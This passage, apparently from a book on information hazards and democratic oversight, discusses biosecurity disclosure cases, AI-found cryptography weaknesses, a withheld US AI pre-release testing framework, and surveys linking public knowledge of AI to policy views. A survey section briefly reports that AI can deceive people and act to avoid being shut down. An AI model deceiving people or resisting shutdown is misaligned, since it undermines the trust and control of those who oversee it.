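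One piece of research can both release dangerous information and lead others to draw attention to it. A Canadian team made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory and published its methods, which were a data hazard. Journalists then drew attention to the methods by spelling out their implications. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, called this an efficient way to spread true information that someone might use to do harm. He drew a little more attention to the episode by using it to argue for better screening of DNA orders, since it is hard to argue publicly for a safeguard without saying what it is for.

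In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues wrote that security rules in biology were poorly suited to controlling information. They recommended that scientists look for hazards before doing an experiment, compare how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclose them in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Some facts pass this test easily. In 2002 the US government said it had enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, but few Americans knew this, and publicising it could only have discouraged an attacker.

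A warning can be worth giving even if it makes an attack more likely. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening this year and would kill 10,000 people, which gives an expected 100 deaths. If a public warning led hospitals to prepare and this cut the toll to 4,000, the warning would save lives on average as long as the chance of an attack stayed below 2.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much a real warning would raise the chance.

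### The al-Qaeda memo

People who worry about attention hazards often cite a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. It came to light by accident after Alan Cullison, a reporter in Afghanistan, bought two computers for $1,100 in late 2001 to replace a smashed laptop. According to ArtsJournal (2004), someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one.

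On 15 April 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he was reading on chemical and biological weapons. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes his message, which said that despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. The two men started a weapons programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

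The message is direct evidence that public alarm can interest a terrorist in a weapon, but al-Zawahiri was probably exaggerating. A Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground had already made news around the world, and in December 1998 bin Laden had told an interviewer that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Al-Zawahiri was also recommending a project to a colleague, and citing the enemy's fear of it helped his case. A single message can't show what al-Qaeda would have done if American officials had kept quiet.

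The warnings may not have been an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because his definition covers only true information. As far as anyone has shown, al-Qaeda never made a working biological weapon, so whoever said making one was simple misled both terrorists and the public. The memo is a good reason for officials not to advertise how easy an attack would be, but it does little to justify hiding what the government spends on defence against one or which laboratories it pays.

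### The bird flu papers

In 2011 experts had to decide whether scientists could publish findings that seemed both true and dangerous. The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The NIH had helped fund both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

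The government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel made up mostly of scientists. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. It thought a pandemic could be so destructive that the benefits of full publication didn't justify the risk. It also wanted a wide debate about such research, so it accepted an attention hazard to avoid a data hazard.

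Many flu researchers disagreed. They argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in viruses from birds, and that countries which had shared samples were entitled to see the results. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, most of them flu researchers. The group favoured publishing everything after a delay. They couldn't find a practical way to give the details to everyone with a good reason to see them and nobody else.

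In March the board read revised papers, heard a classified briefing and changed its mind. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, because it judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and might help to detect a pandemic early. The journals had published both in full by the end of June.

Outsiders could not judge this decision properly because they hadn't heard the briefing. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. The board's staff worked for the NIH, which had funded the experiments. Organisers of mini-publics can steer members in the same way, but outsiders can at least read the briefing those members received.

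The board also saw the papers only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Lewis and colleagues discuss this case, and their first recommendation would have placed the review before the experiments.

Nobody is known to have misused the papers. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014, then resumed in 2017 with a new review panel whose members it did not name. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the panel had approved further work by both teams without any public announcement. By then the 2011 methods were available in university libraries, but the government had not disclosed who approved the new experiments or why. This seems backwards, because voters could have used that information and it would hardly have helped a terrorist.

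### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists did the opposite of what the flu board had first chosen and described a danger as fully as they could. They warned in *Science* against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They feared that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences and natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. They asked scientists not to make such organisms, and funders not to pay for them, unless strong evidence showed they would be safe.

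The scientists published their warning because nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and they thought doing so would take at least ten years. Some researchers had been working openly towards one. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was among them, and she stopped and helped to write the warning, but keeping quiet would not have made the others stop. The group hoped to start a debate before anyone had built a career or a company on the idea.

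Conferences in Paris and Manchester covered the subject in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Other scientists objected to restrictions that might also limit research on mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs. So far, the debate seems to have involved scientists, funders and officials much more than voters.

The mirror life group had an easier decision than the flu board, because a terrorist who read its report could not act on it. But the report will still exist if biology becomes much easier, and readers will then find in it an idea that few people might have had on their own. The group was betting that rules would be in place by then, which seems reasonable given that researchers were already working towards mirror life in public.

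### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons a decade earlier, and the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons. The people who kept the leak secret had caused the harm, unlike the flu researchers and the mirror life group, who had done nothing they needed to hide.

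Officials told residents that the victims had eaten infected meat. Nobody told the doctors about the leak, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. The Soviet government gave the same explanation when the American government asked questions in 1980, and it sent doctors to the United States to repeat the explanation in 1988. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had supported recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, found their account plausible. He understood the science far better than almost any voter, but he was still misled because the Soviet government controlled access to the facts.

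In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible for it. Meselson took a team to the city. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin asked victims' families where each person had been in early April 1979, and the team mapped the places. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on 2 April. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and the samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

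The map would not have helped anyone to make a weapon. The team drew it from home and work addresses, dates and the direction of the wind. Local people could have compiled the same information in 1979, but the Soviet government did not let them, and its weapons programme continued for more than another decade, in breach of the treaty.

A democracy might keep such secrets more responsibly than the Soviet dictatorship did, but people who work in secret can also fail to notice their own mistakes. In 2015 the United States discovered that it had been shipping live anthrax it believed was inactivated. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* counts 575 such shipments to eight countries over a decade. The same article attributes the flu epidemic of 1977 to Soviet vaccine trials or a laboratory accident, and researchers still don't know which.

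Secrecy also does nothing to stop an attacker who already has access. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax for the US Army. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, keeping the public ignorant about anthrax would not have prevented the deaths, and people needed to know more about how the army supervised its laboratories.

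### Secrets about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages, payments and records private. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

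The public had already received two official statements that seemed to conflict. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true, since a significant threat may be years away. But bitcoin owners, for example, couldn't find out whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that protects their bitcoin.

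The government wanted to control the research as well as the results. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it had asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances and a first look at any findings.

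The day before the joint statement appeared, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, had objected to slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure of anything that threatened systems in use. But she argued that people trust cryptography because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her article with approval. She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, though it isn't obvious which way this would bias her.

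History partly supports the case for secrecy. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard found a powerful way to attack ciphers of that kind and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics rediscovered it about fifteen years later. The secret lasted long enough to be useful, but with AI, similar secrets will probably be rediscovered sooner.

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so outsiders can't be sure why it wants a weakness kept quiet. It helped strengthen the 1970s standard against the secret attack, but critics suspected it of sabotage. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it had sabotaged a later standard, as critics had also suspected. For years, critics had no way to tell that only one of these suspicions was justified.

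### The American testing framework

Voters in the United States know even less about how their government decides which AI models are safe to release. The voter in the earlier example wanted to know who would test AI models, who could block a release and who would hear an appeal. Her government now has a framework for testing the most advanced models before release, but it won't publish the answers to her questions.

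The White House's AI framework is officially voluntary, and the White House said it was complete by 1 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework gave the government a 30-day preview of new models. Officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. They had shown a draft to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but didn't publish it.

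Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents in September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group complained that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got access, without any legislation authorising this. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also asked for the framework's text. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little of the framework, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026).

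On 30 October the government refused to release any more, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what it held back:

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
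|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites as covering its legal authority | 7 pages | The privacy of internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could use a model early | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

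The government argued that disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security and that it could not release even part of a record. It has a fair case on some of the messages, because a foreign spy would want to know which firms have early access to a powerful model. It is much less plausible that all seven pages of the framework are dangerous. A terrorist would learn nothing useful from a sentence that names the testing agency or the law that lets it delay a release. In addition, the national security exemption covers only classified information, so either officials classified the framework after August or the earlier report was wrong about its status.

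Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether companies may still share their models with other governments. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet were unclear. A voter who wants strict testing might therefore vote against a government that already does it, or support one that only claims to.

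### What overseers need to know

In most of these cases, the facts that would help an attacker differ from those that would help someone oversee the people in charge.

| Case | Operational detail | Facts for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu research | How to make the virus spread | Who approved and paid for the work, for what reasons and with what precautions |
| Sverdlovsk | How the laboratory produced anthrax | What the laboratory was for, that it had leaked, and who hid this |
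| AI testing | The test questions about weapons, and the abilities that testers tend to miss | Who runs the tests, under what law, what happens when a model fails, and how often one has |

Voters need almost no operational detail. They need to understand policy, and that knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Some overseers do need operational detail, because nobody can judge whether an experiment was worth the risk without knowing what it involved. A few inspectors or legislators with security clearances can study that detail in private and report their conclusions.

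Someone has to decide which facts are operational. Officials should not make that decision alone, because those who have made a mistake will be tempted to hide it by classifying it as operational. American judges, for example, can read withheld records in private and order the government to release the harmless parts.

Some facts that the public needs would also help attackers, such as the names of the algorithms in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses. A hospital needs the names to decide which systems to replace first, and citizens need them to judge whether the government is moving fast enough. But hostile researchers would also learn where to look, and a mathematical problem is much easier to attack when you know that a solution exists. The dates of the discoveries would show whether officials were slow to warn people, but also roughly how capable a model has to be to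 find the weaknesses.

Even the news that somebody is handling a secret can reveal something. In November 2026, a group of respected cryptographers launched a website to assess discoveries like these and promised a statement. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the launch fed rumours of a catastrophe. The statement, which covered a separate set of findings from Anthropic, then reported no practical break in the standards in use. Knodel concludes that waiting before communicating is sometimes more responsible.

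Waiting to publish is easier to defend when there is a deadline. Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so the maker can't ignore the problem forever. Replacing cryptography takes far longer, but the government and the companies could set a date for naming the algorithms and let independent cryptographers and members of Congress examine the findings until then. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027, but they have given no date for publishing what they found. Publication would carry some risk even after everyone had moved, because a spy who had stored old messages might be able to read them.

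A deadline doesn't work for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, because nobody can replace the human body with a more secure version. Such a method may have to stay secret indefinitely, which leaves the public entirely dependent on the outsiders who are allowed to see it. Those outsiders aren't much of a check if the agency that paid for the research also picks them and decides what they hear, as Osterholm thought had happened in 2012.

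## Whether better-informed people want different policies

Much of the disagreement about public understanding is over a factual question, whether people would want different policies on dangerous technologies if they knew more. If they wouldn't, their ignorance matters little. A government that followed the polls would adopt the policies people would want if they were informed, and a mini-public would be an expensive way to learn what a cheap survey already shows. If they would, polls of people who haven't studied a subject are misleading, and a politician who follows them may pass a law that voters would reject if they understood it.

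Knowledge can also change many people's minds without changing the majority view. Suppose that learning about a proposal to test AI models turned 15% of the public from supporters into opponents and another 15% from opponents into supporters. Nearly a third of people would have switched sides, but the poll would look the same. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated that full information would change a typical voter's chance of supporting a given American presidential candidate by about ten percentage points, but the national result by only about three.

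### High and low scorers on AI

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette tested what 2,000 American adults knew about AI and asked how much they thought they knew. It ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence that October, so it had an interest in finding that people were worried.

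Respondents said which of 16 things AI could already do. Most knew it could recommend films and couldn't feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew it could deceive people, and fewer knew it could act to avoid being shut down. Bryson Gillette then compared respondents by how many answers they got right.

| | 12 to 16 right | 8 to 11 right | 0 to 7 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
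| Say possible human extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Want no superhuman AI, or none until it is shown to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Expect someone to build superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Bodies they most often choose to decide on superhuman AI | International, then independent scientific organisations | National regulators, then international scientific organisations | Technology companies, then national regulators |

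High scorers were also more likely to see good reasons to build AI. When asked about AI that could match human experts, 91% of them thought that curing diseases was a good reason to build it, compared with 68% of low scorers. Low scorers were less likely to call almost anything a good reason, for or against, so some of the gap on extinction may come from people who had no firm opinion. But this can't explain most of the gap, because high and low scorers differed much more on risks than on benefits. High scorers were on average 8 points more likely than low scorers to see a good reason to build superhuman AI across the six benefits in the survey, and 25 points more likely to see a good reason not to across the six risks.

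People who claimed expertise had views closer to those of low scorers than to those of high scorers. Among those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. In the same group, 59% expected someone to build superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers and 77% of high scorers. Some of these people probably did know a lot. People who work in AI or machine learning were the most likely of all to support unrestricted development, at 52%, but their careers depend on it.

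### Simulating an informed public

These figures allow a simple calculation of simulated informed opinion, an estimate of what a population would want if everyone knew as much as its best-informed members. About 66% of the whole sample (0.24 × 79 + 0.61 × 65 + 0.15 × 48) called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. If everyone answered as the high scorers did, that share would rise 13 points to 79%, and the share wanting no superhuman AI, or none until it is safe, would rise from 64% to 72%.

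On both questions, more knowledge would enlarge an existing majority. A politician who followed the ordinary poll would therefore take the same side as one who followed the simulated poll, though she might underestimate how strict a law the public would accept.

But the calculation assumes that knowledge caused the difference between the groups, which also differed in other ways. Of the high scorers, 47% were aged 55 or over and 53% had a college education, while 78% of low scorers had no college education. Suppose that 80% of people over 55 and 60% of younger people thought extinction a good reason, however much they knew about AI. If 47% of high scorers and 25% of low scorers were over 55, high scorers would come out more than four points ahead because of their age alone. (All these figures except the 47% are invented.)

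The quiz may also have measured worry. Someone who has read nothing about AI but distrusts it will probably guess that it can deceive people and avoid shutdown, and each answer earns a point. Or worry may lead people to read about AI. In either case, teaching the low scorers more about AI might not make them want the same policies as the high scorers.

Political scientists have a standard way of dealing with differences such as age. Scott Althaus set out the best-known version in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), using large American election surveys from around 1990:

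1. Score each respondent on a quiz about politics.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's answer to a policy question from her score and from characteristics such as age, income, education, sex, race and party. The model lets knowledge have a different effect in different groups.
3. Give everyone the top score, leave their other characteristics as they are, and use the model to predict how they would answer.
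4. Average the predictions and compare the result with the actual poll.

The estimated effect of full information is the average over all respondents of *P*(support | *K* = top score, *X*) − *P*(support | *K* = actual score, *X*), where *K* is knowledge and *X* is the respondent's other characteristics. The estimate gives a poor young woman with a low score the views of poor young women with high scores, rather than those of the richer, older men who tend to do best on political quizzes.

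Althaus found that full information would change the answers by about six or seven percentage points on average, and by much more on a few questions. For example, the simulated public was more liberal than the real one on abortion and more sceptical of big government. The 13-point gap on extinction is about twice his average, but Bryson Gillette published it without adjusting it as Althaus did, so the true effect of knowledge is probably smaller.

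The adjustment can be too small as well as too large. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens objected that a general quiz misses the facts that bear on a particular policy. A voter may know which party controls Congress but not whether crime is rising, which should affect her view of prisons. Someone who knows exactly what chatbots can do may not know which body could stop a company from releasing one. An adjustment that treats everyone as having top marks in the quiz could therefore miss the effect of facts that might change their minds. No adjustment can account for differences that the survey didn't measure, such as curiosity or suspicion of large companies.

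### Other surveys on AI

A larger survey also found that people who know more about AI are more likely to want rules for it, but the link appears weak. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Three questions tested whether people could identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. About 23% answered all three correctly.

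These people agreed more strongly than everyone else that AI needs regulation, by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 7, after adjustment for age, education, income, political views, trust and country. The average answer was 5.28. Even if knowledge caused the whole difference, bringing everyone up to three right answers would raise the average by only about 0.2 points.

Careless respondents may have produced part of even this small difference. Almost 40% of the sample failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions. Someone who clicks at random will usually get a knowledge question wrong, and will average about 4 on a seven-point scale, well below 5.28. On the other hand, Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for how risky people thought AI was. If knowledge makes people support regulation by making them more worried, that adjustment would hide some of the effect of knowledge.

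They also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People with three right answers preferred governments to firms more strongly than everyone else did, but preferred safety to innovation about as strongly. This partly agrees with the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which low scorers leaned towards companies. The results suggest that knowledge may have more to do with whom people want in charge than with how much safety they want.

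Being well informed about AI is also different from having high social status. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The advantaged group preferred governments to firms more strongly, as people who knew more about AI did, but it cared less about safety relative to innovation. A public that adopted the views of high-status people might therefore want quite different policies from one that adopted the views of people who do well on AI quizzes.

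*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that Swedes who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. This fits the American survey, in which self-described experts were more doubtful than high scorers that anyone would build superhuman AI. But self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a test score, so the Swedish result doesn't show that people who actually know more about AI expect uncontrollable superintelligence later.

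Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) also used self-ratings in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, drawing on a June 2023 German survey of 1,506 people. They modelled how interest in AI, exposure to news about it, political views and support for rules depend on one another. In their model, people who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the European Union's AI law, while support for legal requirements depended more on politics and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. However, they built the model so that news exposure could affect attitudes but not the reverse, so it can't show whether fear of AI leads people to look for news about it.

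*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, reports several studies in which people who did worse on a test of how AI works were more willing to use it. Tully and her colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, and they warn that explaining it may make it less appealing. But the low scorers also thought AI less capable and less ethical, and feared its effect on humanity more. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, high scorers worried more. The results may conflict because the first test is about how AI works, while the survey's test gives points for knowing about some of its dangers. Willingness to use a chatbot is also weak evidence of whether someone wants the government to test it.

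AI professionals know more about AI than almost any member of the public, and they are often less cautious. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 academics and industry staff who work on AI and 212 other people. Among the professionals, 31% thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the others. They recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so the exact figures may not apply more widely, but the gap is large. Loakman and Lin point out that professionals may earn more if they can develop products faster, while other people's work is at stake. A simulation that treated AI professionals as the best-informed members of the public would reflect their interests as well as their knowledge.

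### Food, nuclear power and science in general

Researchers have studied other technologies for much longer. The small positive correlation that Allum and colleagues found is an average, but one can also use their results to calculate a figure for each subject and kind of knowledge. A figure of 0.14, for instance, means that someone whose knowledge is one standard deviation above average tends to be 0.14 standard deviations more favourable, after adjustment for age, sex and education.

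| Attitude towards | Knowledge of textbook science | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

These figures are all small. A figure of 0.14 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in people's attitudes. For genetically modified (GM) food, knowing some biology predicts support better than knowing textbook science does. Allum and colleagues write that using biology knowledge brings the link between knowledge and support back to a strength similar to that for science in general, but by their coefficients it is only about half as strong.

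The worldwide study by Sturgis and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.16 among about 107,000 people, but its test of scientific literacy was very easy. People earned points for knowing that studying diseases is part of science, for saying they had understood a definition of science, and for having heard of vaccines. The attitude questions asked whether scientists' work benefits people and whether science and technology will improve life for the next generation. Someone could answer yes to both and still want a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, so the correlation doesn't show what well-informed people think about any particular rule.

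Philip Fernbach and colleagues surveyed Americans, French people and Germans for *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019). They quizzed participants on science and genetics and asked how well they thought they understood GM food. The more strongly people opposed it, the worse they did on the quiz and the better they thought they understood the subject. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

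This conflicts with the older surveys, which found almost no link between textbook knowledge and attitudes to GM food. It conflicts more directly with the earlier British finding that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to have strong views, either for or against it. The samples may explain the differences. More than 90% of the Americans in Fernbach's main study opposed GM food to some degree, so there were few enthusiasts to compare with the opponents. A study with more enthusiasts might have found that they had strong views and high knowledge scores.

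Fernbach's result still suggests that extreme views will be hard to correct with information, because people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to listen. But misplaced confidence doesn't always go with opposition to a technology. People who overestimated their knowledge of GM food tended to want less of it, while Americans who called themselves experts on AI were unusually keen to develop it without restrictions.

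### When knowledge divides people

On some subjects, people who know more about science disagree more with one another. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the common belief that Americans worry too little about climate change because they don't understand it. In January 2010, 1,540 adults answered eight basic science questions and fourteen math problems. They also rated the risks of climate change and nuclear power from 0 to 10, and answered questions about their values.

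Ratings of climate risk varied far more with people's values than with their knowledge. People who accepted social hierarchy and disliked government interference rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, compared with 7.4 among people who favoured equality and collective action. The table shows the differences in ratings, calculated from the study's regressions, between people with low and high scores in science and mathematics (one standard deviation below and above the average).

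| | People who favour equality and collective action | People who favour hierarchy and individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.2 points more worried | 0.7 points less worried |
| Nuclear power | 1.1 points less worried | 2.2 points less worried |

On climate change, the gap between the two sides was slightly wider among people with high scores, at about 5.6 points compared with about 4.7 among low scorers. Most of the disagreement was present even among people who knew very little, so education can't explain most of it.

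Kahan and colleagues emphasise that the gap also widened on nuclear power. But people of both outlooks were less worried about it if they had higher scores, and this effect was larger than the widening. The lower concern is roughly what the deficit model predicts.

Drummond and Fischhoff examined more topics in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (2017), using a nationally representative American survey. They measured people's highest qualification, the science classes they had taken and their knowledge of scientific facts. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with both politics and religion, while beliefs about climate change varied with politics alone. These divisions were larger among people with more education and knowledge. On GM food, which people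 argue about for other reasons, the better informed were not more divided by politics or religion.

Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern much as Downs explains rational ignorance. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it. Colleagues may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who says he is worried about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both have a reason to believe what their friends believe, and the better they are at science and mathematics, the better they are at finding arguments for it.

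There are simpler explanations. Educated people may be more aware of what their party's leaders say, or more confident defending it. They may also have read more, but from sources that already agreed with them. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, and Kahan and colleagues call their own provisional.

AI doesn't yet seem to divide people in this way. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology had no clear effect on whether people supported regulating AI or on what kind of regulation they preferred. If the parties took opposite sides, well-informed voters might be the first to follow them. Research on dangerous pathogens may already be closer to a partisan issue, at least in the United States, where people came to disagree along party lines about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The best time to inform people about a technology is therefore probably before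 politicians make it partisan, though that is also when the fewest people are interested.

### Experiments

To find out whether information changes people's minds, researchers have to give it to some people at random and compare them with the rest. In a national telephone survey, Gilens told some respondents that foreign aid took less than one cent of every dollar the American government spent. About three in five of them wanted to cut foreign aid, compared with about four in five of those who weren't told. The effect was greatest among people who knew most about politics in general, so well-informed people were still open to a new fact.

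Foreign aid is a favourable case, because many Americans think it takes far more of the budget than it does, and the correct figure bears directly on the policy. Explaining how something works can also change attitudes, even without addressing what the government should do. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016) that about 400 words on how greenhouse gases trap heat made Americans, including conservatives, more likely to accept that climate change is real. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues reported an experiment in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019) in which students who spent five weeks learning the science behind GM food became more favourable to it and more willing to eat it.

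Both results support the deficit model more than most of its critics would expect. They also show that the divisions in Kahan's survey don't prove that explanations are useless, since someone can hold the view typical of her side and still change her mind when she learns how something works. But students taking a course pay more attention than voters do, and neither experiment was mainly about which laws people wanted.

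Experiments on AI have had less effect on policy views. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had 2,440 American adults read different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, ranging from 2026 to 2060. The forecasts made little difference to whether people wanted the government to retrain workers or pay everyone a basic income. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counters the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, but greater worry doesn't necessarily change what people want the law to do.

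Other messages have affected policy views. The experiments in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* changed people's policy preferences by describing AI's effects on the economy, though political messages are meant to persuade as well as inform. In deliberative polls, people who studied particular uses of AI in public services became more supportive of those uses than a control group did. Cremaschi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that support for regulating AI tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination. Particular facts about a decision seem to change people's views of it more than a general forecast does, as Gilens would have expected.

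Many projects that inform people about AI don't measure policy views. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), for example, compared people who used a visual guide to the risks and benefits of AI with a baseline group. It measured whether people found the guide helpful, easy to use and attractive, and how long they took, but not whether their opinions of AI regulation changed.

There is experimental evidence that facts can change what people want, but the link between knowing more about AI and wanting stricter rules for it is still only a correlation. These surveys also haven't shown that scientific knowledge makes people more divided. A better test for AI would randomly assign people to three groups. One would read about how developers train language models. Another would read about who may test a model, who can block its release and what else the legislature could do. A control group would read about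 something unrelated. All three would then give their views on the same bill, and again some months later. If only the explanation of the law and the options changed people's views, there would be little reason to teach voters how the models work. Researchers could run the same test on views about experiments with dangerous viruses, without explaining how to do them.

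## Whether public pressure works without technical knowledge

Voters who know little about a technology can still put pressure on politicians, because officials may try to satisfy them if enough of them care about a decision. Salience, the weight people give an issue, might therefore achieve much of what democratic theorists expect from public understanding.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has the best-known theory of why it matters whether voters pay attention. For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers. Takeover rules affect who controls a country's largest companies, but hardly any voters follow them. Legislators therefore had little to lose by deferring to managers, who knew the subject best, and organised managers largely set the rules. Culpepper attributes their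 influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

Executive pay, which he also studied, attracts far more attention, and managers find it harder to get their way. In the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he summarises his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Mark Smith's research, as summarised in American Affairs, had a similar result. Smith looked at more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

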